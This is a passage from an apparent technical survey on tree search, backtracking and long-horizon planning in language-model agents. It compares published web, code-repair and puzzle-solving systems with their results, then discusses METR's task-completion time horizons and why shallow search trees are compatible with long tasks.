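The shopping result is the least convincing, because LATS's lead of three percentage points over Reflexion amounts to one or two of the 50 tasks. In WebShop, the simulated shop, an attempt ends with a purchase, and how well the product matches the request guides later attempts. LATS could make up to 30 attempts per task. The shop can be reset, so wrong purchases did no harm, but on a real website LATS might have bought several wrong products before finding the right one.

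Reducing the maximum depth on HotPotQA from seven to four lowered accuracy only slightly. Most questions needed at most four steps, and longer paths tended to get stuck, so the length of the task limited the useful search depth. The search still used about 173,000 tokens on average for each question it solved.

### Repairing code

Code repair is a better fit for real branching because version control can restore files exactly. *SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2024) used Monte Carlo tree search to fix bugs in real Python projects. Each state pointed to a commit, a saved version of the code, which the program loaded to return to that state. The tests ran in a separate container that the program reset before every run. The agent could plan, search the code, edit files and run tests, so a commit and a clean container covered nearly everything it could change. If an agent also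 starts servers or background jobs, commits don't capture their state.

The selection rule adds two terms to UCT:

Q + c × √(ln N / n) + α × e^(−β(d − 1)) − γ × √d

Here d is the depth of the state, and α, β and γ are constants that the designer sets. The third term favours states near the root and fades quickly with depth, and the last term is a penalty that grows slowly with depth. Together they make the search more likely to try different approaches early and less likely to follow one approach too far.

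The evaluator returned a score and a written explanation, and the program gave the model the explanation when it went back to the parent state. Without the explanation, the model tended to propose nearly the same action again. In one case, the agent edited the code, its tests passed, and it reported that the bug was fixed. The evaluator gave a low score because the tests missed some cases. After returning to the earlier state with this feedback, the agent wrote new tests, which failed, and then corrected the code.

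On the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite, the search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 25.7% to 31.0%. Four other models gained between four and seven percentage points. The trees could be up to 20 levels deep, with at most 100 iterations per bug, and the number of fixed bugs was still rising near the iteration limit. When the search had found a correct fix, the evaluator's scores ranked it first 73% of the time. A debate among several copies of the model raised this to 84%.

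Antoniades and colleagues compared the search with single runs of the same agent, so their experiment doesn't show whether tree search beats independent attempts that use as much computation. Zainullina and colleagues show how far an agent can get without returning to any earlier state. They trained a critic model on 80,000 bug-fixing attempts to estimate the chance that an action leads to success, and used it to guide the agent in two ways. In one-step lookahead, the agent proposed four actions and carried out the one the critic scored highest. In best-of-N, the agent made five complete attempts in fresh containers, and the critic chose among them. They tested both methods on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs checked by people, and restarted any attempt that ended without a submitted fix.

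| Method | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| One-step lookahead | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| Best of five attempts | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Both | 40.0% | 40.0% |

These gains are larger than those of SWE-Search, although the bugs, agents and evaluators differ. A trained critic with independent attempts is therefore the baseline to compare tree search against. Considering more than eight candidates per step in the lookahead brought no further improvement. The lookahead also raised the critic's scores for failed attempts, which is the score inflation described earlier. Zainullina and colleagues suggest retraining the critic on the misleading attempts that the search finds.

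### Imagining the outcome first

WebDreamer simulates candidate actions instead of trying each one on the real site. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for live websites, where nobody can reset the server. The model proposes several actions, drops the irrelevant ones, and writes a short description of how the page would change after each of the others. GPT-4o scores these imagined outcomes, and the agent carries out the action with the best average score. It then looks at the real page and starts again, so errors in the simulation don't carry over to the next step.

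The table compares three agents on 233 VisualWebArena tasks, all using GPT-4o. The last two columns cover the shopping tasks only.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Actions per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 17.6% | 4.5 | 88 seconds |
| Tree search with real actions | 26.2% | 11.4 | 786 seconds |
| WebDreamer | 23.6% | 4.5 | 179 seconds |

WebDreamer solved six fewer tasks than the tree search, a gap that could be chance, and took less than a quarter of the time. On 100 tasks on live websites, where the tree search couldn't run, WebDreamer raised success from 26% to 37%. Scoring the proposed actions without simulating them helped much less, so the predictions added information.

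These results used a simulation horizon of one action. When Gu and colleagues extended the horizon to two and three actions, WebDreamer still beat the agent without simulation, but by less. To simulate a second action, the model has to choose it from a page it has only predicted. It often chose a button or link that would have been useful but wasn't in its description of the page. As a result, every path seemed to make progress, and the scores no longer separated good first actions from bad ones.

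Websites also don't provide a list of legal moves like the one that kept RAP's simulated plans possible in Blocksworld. And a simulator can't supply facts that only the website has. It may correctly predict that a click opens a list of hard disks, but it can't determine whether any costs less than $50.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Even a careful search on a live website may reach an action with permanent effects. Koh and colleagues suggest training a classifier to recognise and block such actions. But many tasks require a permanent action, such as placing an order or publishing a post, so the search also needs a way to continue afterwards.

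*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) uses a best-first search that postpones these actions. Before a click, simple rules flag most buttons as risky, except those with labels such as "search" or "back". The program prefers safe actions early in the task. After a risky action, it checks whether the browser sent any of the types of request that usually change data on the server. If the action did change something, the program discards all earlier states and makes the current page the root of a new tree. Only about 37% of the flagged actions turned out to be destructive.

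To return to an earlier state, the program opens the nearest page it can reach directly by its address, then repeats only the clicks and entries made since. It does this in a second browser tab and compares the page with the stored version before each action. If they differ, it stops and leaves the main tab as it was. Both tabs use the same server, so repeating the steps could also repeat a harmful action that the rules missed. On websites that change constantly, the comparison may always fail, and the search then becomes a single path.

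WebOperator solved 54.6% of the WebArena tasks using GPT-4o. Dihan and colleagues also tested it on a subset of 155 tasks, adding its parts one at a time.

| Version | Tasks solved | Actions generated per task |
|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 47.7% | 9.3 |
| With checks that reject invalid actions | 53.5% | 8.7 |
| Several varied candidates, no tree | 54.8% | 25.3 |
| With a plain tree search | 51.6% | 24.8 |
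| With rules for risky actions and for choosing the next one | 58.7% | 29.7 |
| With checked backtracking, the full system | 60.0% | 31.3 |

Adding a plain tree search reduced the number of solved tasks by five. The full system solved eight more tasks than the best version without a tree. Rejecting invalid actions helped the simple agent almost as much, letting it solve seven more tasks than the previous version with fewer actions.

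### What limited the depth

The searches stopped at very different depths, and usually for reasons that had little to do with the length of the task.

| Search | Greatest depth | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | 5 actions | Computing costs, with a reset for each return |
| LATS on questions | 7 actions | The questions rarely needed more than four |
| SWE-Search | 20 actions | The budget of 100 iterations, and errors in choosing the final fix |
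| Zainullina and colleagues | 1 action | No reliable way to restore a container |
| WebDreamer | 1 simulated action | Drift of the simulator |
| WebOperator | 5 actions | A budget of 20 steps per task, and permanent changes |

Wei and colleagues list 20 to 50 rollouts as typical for agents, with a depth equal to the length of the task. Gu and colleagues timed the agent without search at 16 to 20 seconds per action. At that speed, running 20 rollouts of a 20-step task one after another takes about two hours, not counting resets. Rollouts can run in parallel on separate copies of the environment, which is practical for a code repository but seldom for a live website.

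### Whether today's agents use trees

According to Dihan and colleagues, conventional web agents choose one action at a time from the current page. Their WebArena comparison includes ten systems, four of which use tree search. One of these, WebOperator, came first, solving 54.6% of tasks. The next three systems, at 53.0%, 52.1% and 45.7%, don't use tree search, and the second-best system that does solved 37.2%. The systems use different models, so the ranking is rough, but it suggests that how well an agent reads pages and chooses actions matters more than whether it searches.

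These papers don't cover the commercial agents of late 2026, so they don't show whether any of those agents run an explicit tree search. The experiments tested agents mostly on websites and code repositories, with little on agents that operate a whole desktop. They also used models from 2023 to 2025, and a stronger model that makes fewer mistakes has less to gain from backtracking.

An agent can also recover without a tree. If a test fails, the agent can edit the file again or load an older commit, and the record of the failed attempt stays in its prompt. In WebOperator's runs, about 60% of the solved tasks needed no backtracking. For a new agent, it therefore still makes sense to start with a single path, as recommended earlier, but with checks on each action, then try several attempts, and use a tree only if those fall short. Each extra attempt needs its own sandbox, and a tree is worth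 testing only when the program can restore states exactly and without much time or compute.

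## Planning tasks longer than the tree can reach

Software projects and long proofs can take hundreds or thousands of dependent steps, while the searches described so far reach between one level and a few dozen. If a search has a 99% chance of keeping a solvable state at each level, its chance of still having one after 1,000 levels is about 0.004%. Models that reason in one long text have the same problem. Those that Guo and colleagues tested fell to 50% accuracy after 19 to 31 exact steps.

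The methods that do handle long tasks reduce the amount of work that has to go right before something corrects it.

### A million moves by voting

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that runs a check after every step. It solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a wrong move.

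Each call to the model handles one move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy that works for any even number of disks, the current position and the previous move. The model writes the next move and the resulting position, and the program passes both to the next call. Nothing else carries over, so the model never has to find the current position in a long text.

The program samples answers for the same move until one answer has k more votes than any other. Suppose each sample is right with probability p, and all the wrong samples agree with one another, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. If every vote in it went the other way, the wrong answer would win, and this reversed sequence is less likely by a factor of ((1 − p) / p)^k. Every way of winning pairs with a way of losing like this, so the right answer wins with probability

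1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

At p = 99% and k = 3, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a million moves. The table gives the chance that all 1,048,575 of them are right.

| One sample is right | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| 99% | 0% | 0% | 34% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 0% | 35% | 99.9% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

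If each vote is correct with probability p = 99%, each extra vote in the required lead makes errors 99 times rarer, so a task a hundred times longer needs a lead only about one vote larger. The compute for each step therefore grows very slowly with the length of the task.

Voting is this cheap only when each call writes a small piece of the solution. If one call wrote 500 moves, two samples would agree only if all 500 moves matched. With p = 99% and a target of 90% for the whole puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues' formula implies that writing 100 moves per call costs about twice as much as writing one, and writing 500 costs about 110 times as much.

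Before the full run, they estimated p for several models on a sample of moves. Small models without long reasoning made about as few errors as some reasoning models, and the error rate hardly changed as the number of disks grew. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, with k = 3, which required at least 3.1 million calls.

The formula assumes that errors in different samples are independent. In a test that ran 10,000 moves twice, no move went wrong both times. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence predicts, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Such moves are a problem because voting favors the answer the model gives most often. If the model is right only 40% of the time on some move, a vote with k = 3 picks the right answer only 23% of the time.

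MAKER reduces this risk by discarding suspicious answers and sampling again. About one in a thousand short answers was wrong, compared with about one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens, so the program rejected anything over 750 tokens. It also rejected answers in the wrong format instead of repairing them, which reduced the number of moves where both votes were wrong.

The experiment by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had shown that working in short pieces is not enough by itself. MAKER reduced each request to one move, but it also supplied the strategy and added voting.

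### Who supplied the steps

The obvious objection is that people had already done the planning. The strategy in the prompt leaves exactly one right move in each position, so the model needs no search or lookahead, despite the puzzle's enormous solution depth. A few lines of code would print the same million moves.

Meyerson and colleagues accept this. They distinguish insight (finding a strategy) from execution (carrying it out) and say they tested only execution. They chose a puzzle with a known answer to study how errors build up when none is tolerable. That is a reasonable defence, and the result refutes the idea that an unreliable model must fail on any long enough task. But it is weak evidence about tasks where finding the steps is the hard part.

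They have also tried having the model find the steps. In an early version, some calls split a task into two simpler ones and propose a way to combine the results, and other calls vote on the proposals. The splitting continues until the pieces are small enough to solve. They report promising results on multiplying long numbers, though there are well-known ways to split that task. They leave open whether some important problems have no such decomposition, or have one that would take too much computation to find.

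Voting is also a weaker safeguard than checking answers. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) describes MAKER's voting as random redundancy, in contrast to a sound test of each answer.

### Coarse plans and replanning

Most long tasks don't come with a strategy, so the agent has to plan, and its plan can be coarser than its actions. Sharon notes that one thought can stand for a sequence of related actions, which planning researchers call a macro-operator. If each thought covers 20 actions, a five-level tree reaches 100 actions ahead.

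The evaluator has to judge predicted situations, and a model's prediction of where 20 actions lead may be badly wrong. The program can limit the effect of such errors by carrying out only the first stage of the plan, observing the real result and planning again from there. Each error then affects only one stage, and each tree can be shallow. WebDreamer did this with stages of one action each.

As with backtracking in a tree, how well this works depends mostly on whether the agent notices its failures. Suppose a task has 20 stages, each attempt at a stage succeeds 90% of the time, and the agent can try each stage up to three times. The agent finishes the task 98% of the time if it notices every failure, but only 64% of the time if it notices 80% of them.

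*ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller et al., 2023) describes an agent that first tries a task directly. If the agent judges that it has failed, the model splits the task into smaller ones, and the agent treats each of these in the same way, so harder tasks get more detailed plans. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, its success rate was up to 28 percentage points higher than that of earlier agents. This is decent evidence for splitting tasks on demand, but these tasks take tens of actions, far fewer than the thousands in a real project.

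Splitting a task also goes wrong when the pieces interfere with one another. Suppose block C sits on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. An agent that first puts A on B has to take it off again to put B on C. An agent that first puts B on C has buried A under both. The efficient plan moves C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. To find it, the agent has to consider both goals before acting on either. Planning researchers have known this problem as the Sussman anomaly since the 1970s. An agent that replans can recover by making extra moves, which is acceptable with blocks but may not be when the agent is changing a customer's database.

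### Having the model write the search

If the rules are exact, the model can write code for the search once instead of taking part in every step. In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) had a model write two short Python functions for each type of puzzle, one that lists every legal next state and one that checks whether a state is a solution. For the Game of 24, the first function takes the remaining numbers and returns every result of combining two of them. An ordinary breadth-first or depth-first search then runs the functions without calling the model again.

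This approach solved every problem in four standard sets, including the Game of 24 and Blocksworld, with a few model calls per set. Katz and colleagues calculated that searches that call a model at each step would need hundreds of thousands of calls for the same sets and still solve fewer problems. The model's mistakes are now bugs in a short program, so a person can find them by testing and fix each one once for all the puzzles.

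Even with exact code, the number of states grows exponentially, so the program needs a heuristic to decide which states to try first. The model can write that too. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, asked models for several heuristics per type of problem, tried them on small training problems and kept the best. In Blocksworld, a simple heuristic might count the blocks in the wrong place and add one for each block stacked on top of them. The chosen heuristics solved more unseen problems than the standard general-purpose ones, even though they ran in a slow Python planner and the standard ones ran in fast C++ planners.

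Long solutions are less of an obstacle to such programs than to a tree of thoughts, partly because of the pruning rule from classical planning that Hamm and Ajanovic applied to the Game of 24. If combinations of two facts are enough to solve a problem, the program keeps a state only if it contains a pair of facts that no earlier state contained. A problem with 100 possible facts has 4,950 pairs, so the program keeps at most 4,950 states, however many moves the solution takes. Most planning problems with a single goal fact need combinations of at most two facts, and planners often handle larger goals one fact at a time. The compute depends on how many facts the program must track together, and only indirectly on the length of the plan.

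These methods all require a state that code can represent exactly. They work for moving blocks, scheduling and routing, but nobody can list all the legal next states of an essay or a negotiation.

### Passing the problem to a planner

LLM+P, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses an existing classical planner to find the plan. A person first describes the possible actions in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. For example, picking up a block requires that nothing is on top of the block and the hand is empty, and afterward the hand holds the block. The language model translates the user's request into a PDDL list of objects, starting facts and goals. The planner then finds a plan, and the model translates it into ordinary prose. Liu and colleagues found that LLM+P produced the best possible plan for most of their robot problems, while the model alone usually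 failed to produce even a workable one.

The planner can guarantee its plan only for the problem it receives. If the model leaves out the fact that a box is locked, a plan that involves opening the box will be valid for the problem as described but won't work in practice.

LLM+P is also one side of a wider dispute about whether language models can plan at all. Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that they can't plan by themselves. Their evidence included tests in which only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. Renaming the blocks and actions without changing the problem's logic made the results much worse, which suggests that the model was recalling similar plans. They also argued that a model spends the same time on each token however hard the problem is, so it can't be running a search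 whose length depends on the problem.

Kambhampati and colleagues do see a role for language models in generating plans. In their proposed design, the model suggests a plan, exact checkers list its errors, and the model tries again. Any plan the loop accepts has passed every check, but the model still has to produce one that passes. With GPT-4, this loop solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds, but only about 10% when the names were disguised.

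Reasoning models have since weakened the strong form of the claim. The argument about time per token doesn't apply to them, because they can write more tokens on harder problems. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), from the same group, tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only about 24% of a set of problems that needed at least 20 steps. In a November 2025 comparison by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 solved about as many planning problems as LAMA, a strong classical planner. Disguising the names still hurt performance, though less than in tests of earlier models.

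So the claim that language models can't plan is no longer accurate. But Kambhampati's practical advice to use an exact checker wherever one exists still makes sense, because a model's plan isn't guaranteed to be correct and accuracy falls as plans get longer.

### Proof search with an exact checker

In formal proof, an exact checker helps a lot on long problems. Lean checks every step, so a wrong step wastes computing time but can't corrupt the proof. Checking also makes it safe to split a proof into lemmas, smaller statements that the main proof uses, because the search never has to return to a lemma it has proved.

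Suppose a proof needs 50 lemmas, and each attempt at a lemma succeeds once in 100 tries. Proving them one at a time takes about 5,000 tries on average. Writing all 50 at once, without checking any, would succeed once in 10^100 tries. Because the checker verifies each lemma separately, the tries add instead of multiplying, and no tree has to be deeper than the hardest lemma requires.

DeepMind's AlphaProof combined tree search in Lean with reinforcement learning on millions of problems that another model had translated from ordinary mathematics. For the hardest problems, it also generated variants of the problem and kept training on them before trying again. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it took up to three days on problems that contestants had to solve in two sessions of four and a half hours. Because Lean checks proofs exactly, the result of a long search can be trusted,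 but the search may still take a great deal of computing.

Someone also has to choose the lemmas. A false lemma wastes the search below it, which is why Aristotle also tries to disprove its goals. A true but irrelevant lemma is harder to detect because Lean will accept its proof. Lean also checks only the formal statement, which may not mean what the mathematician intended.

Some of the machine-checked proofs of 2026 are far longer than any search tree described here. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, found with the company's model Claude. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased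 model, which had received most of its problems as a single prompt, as Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI*. These accounts describe how much people contributed, but not whether a search program organised the model's attempts. The depth of any search tree behind a proof cannot be inferred from the proof's length.

### Time horizons of a day and more

Language models can complete some tasks with hundreds of dependent steps, so they are not limited to what a shallow tree can reach. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

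The best-known measurements of how long a task AI can complete come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR pays experts to do the tasks, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and fits a curve that relates the agents' chance of success to the experts' time.

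| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| o3 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |

The last two figures are from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had so few tasks that were long enough. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026), and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

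METR added much longer tasks in November, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

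A horizon measures difficulty, not the number of steps or hours an agent spends working. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. At a 50% horizon, an agent's chance of success can still vary widely from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

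The exact figures are also less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could plausibly move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

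Work inside companies gives lower figures. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs trained models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares OpenAI's internal results with METR-style horizons estimated from a general capability index. At an 80% success rate, the September estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's own figure, which works out at about 12 minutes. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can grade. Impossible or badly specified tasks may also explain part of the gap, since an 80% horizon drops sharply if they make up even a fifth of the total.

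Yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also describes agents that, under human direction, carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Even the lower figures are hard to reconcile with a general limit of a few dozen steps, because a two-hour research task can easily involve more actions.

### Why long tasks and shallow trees are compatible

The depth of a tree is how far a program looks ahead before it commits to an action. An agent doesn't need to look ahead to the end of its task. It can edit a file, run the tests, read the error and decide what to do next. The environment supplies the true state after each action, so the agent never has to keep 300 predicted states accurate in its text.

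METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which every fix reveals new problems. Nobody could plan all the fixes in advance, or needs to. METR excludes long tasks that people could easily split into independent pieces, such as a thousand separate maths problems. By that standard, the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi is hardly a long task, because it consists of two 19-disk puzzles with one move of the largest disk between them, and the positions where these parts meet are all known in advance.

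Error correction accounts for much of the gain. Suppose a day-long task takes 300 actions. If every mistake were fatal, an agent could make mistakes on at most 0.23% of actions and still succeed half the time. If it notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten, it can make mistakes on 2.3% of actions, or about seven in the whole task, with the same success rate. METR's original paper attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

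Reasoning models also backtrack within their own text, so an agent may do several short searches before each action. Each search needs to go no deeper than the next point where the agent can check the result. The depth limit therefore rules out long stretches of work in which nothing outside the model corrects it, but not long tasks in general.

### What remains exposed

The tree's limited reach affects tasks without feedback the most. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

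These results fit the explanation above, but they don't prove it. Tasks that are easy to check also make good training material for reinforcement learning, so the models may have been trained more on them. Either way, a deeper tree wouldn't help much, because its evaluator would lack the same information that the agent lacks.

An agent can't retry an irreversible choice. If it makes three such choices and gets each right 95% of the time, it gets all three right only 86% of the time, however good it is at repairing other mistakes. One of the better uses of shallow search in a long task is to compare options just before the agent sends, deletes or publishes something. The agent can follow a single path most of the time and save the extra computation for these decisions.

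Some errors show up only after the agent has built more work on them. A badly chosen database format, for example, may cause no trouble until the last week of a project. Suppose a task has 40 one-hour stages, and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. If a check after every stage catches each mistake and the agent repeats the failed stages, the task takes about 44 hours on average. If the only check comes at the end and doesn't show where the mistake was, the agent has to redo the whole task until it gets all 40 stages right in one attempt. That takes 68 attempts on average, or about 2,700 hours. Adding a check halfway reduces the total to about 330 hours.

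Builders can often create such a check. In a software project, for example, the agent can first build a crude version that runs from start to finish, so that a bad database format causes a failure on the first day.
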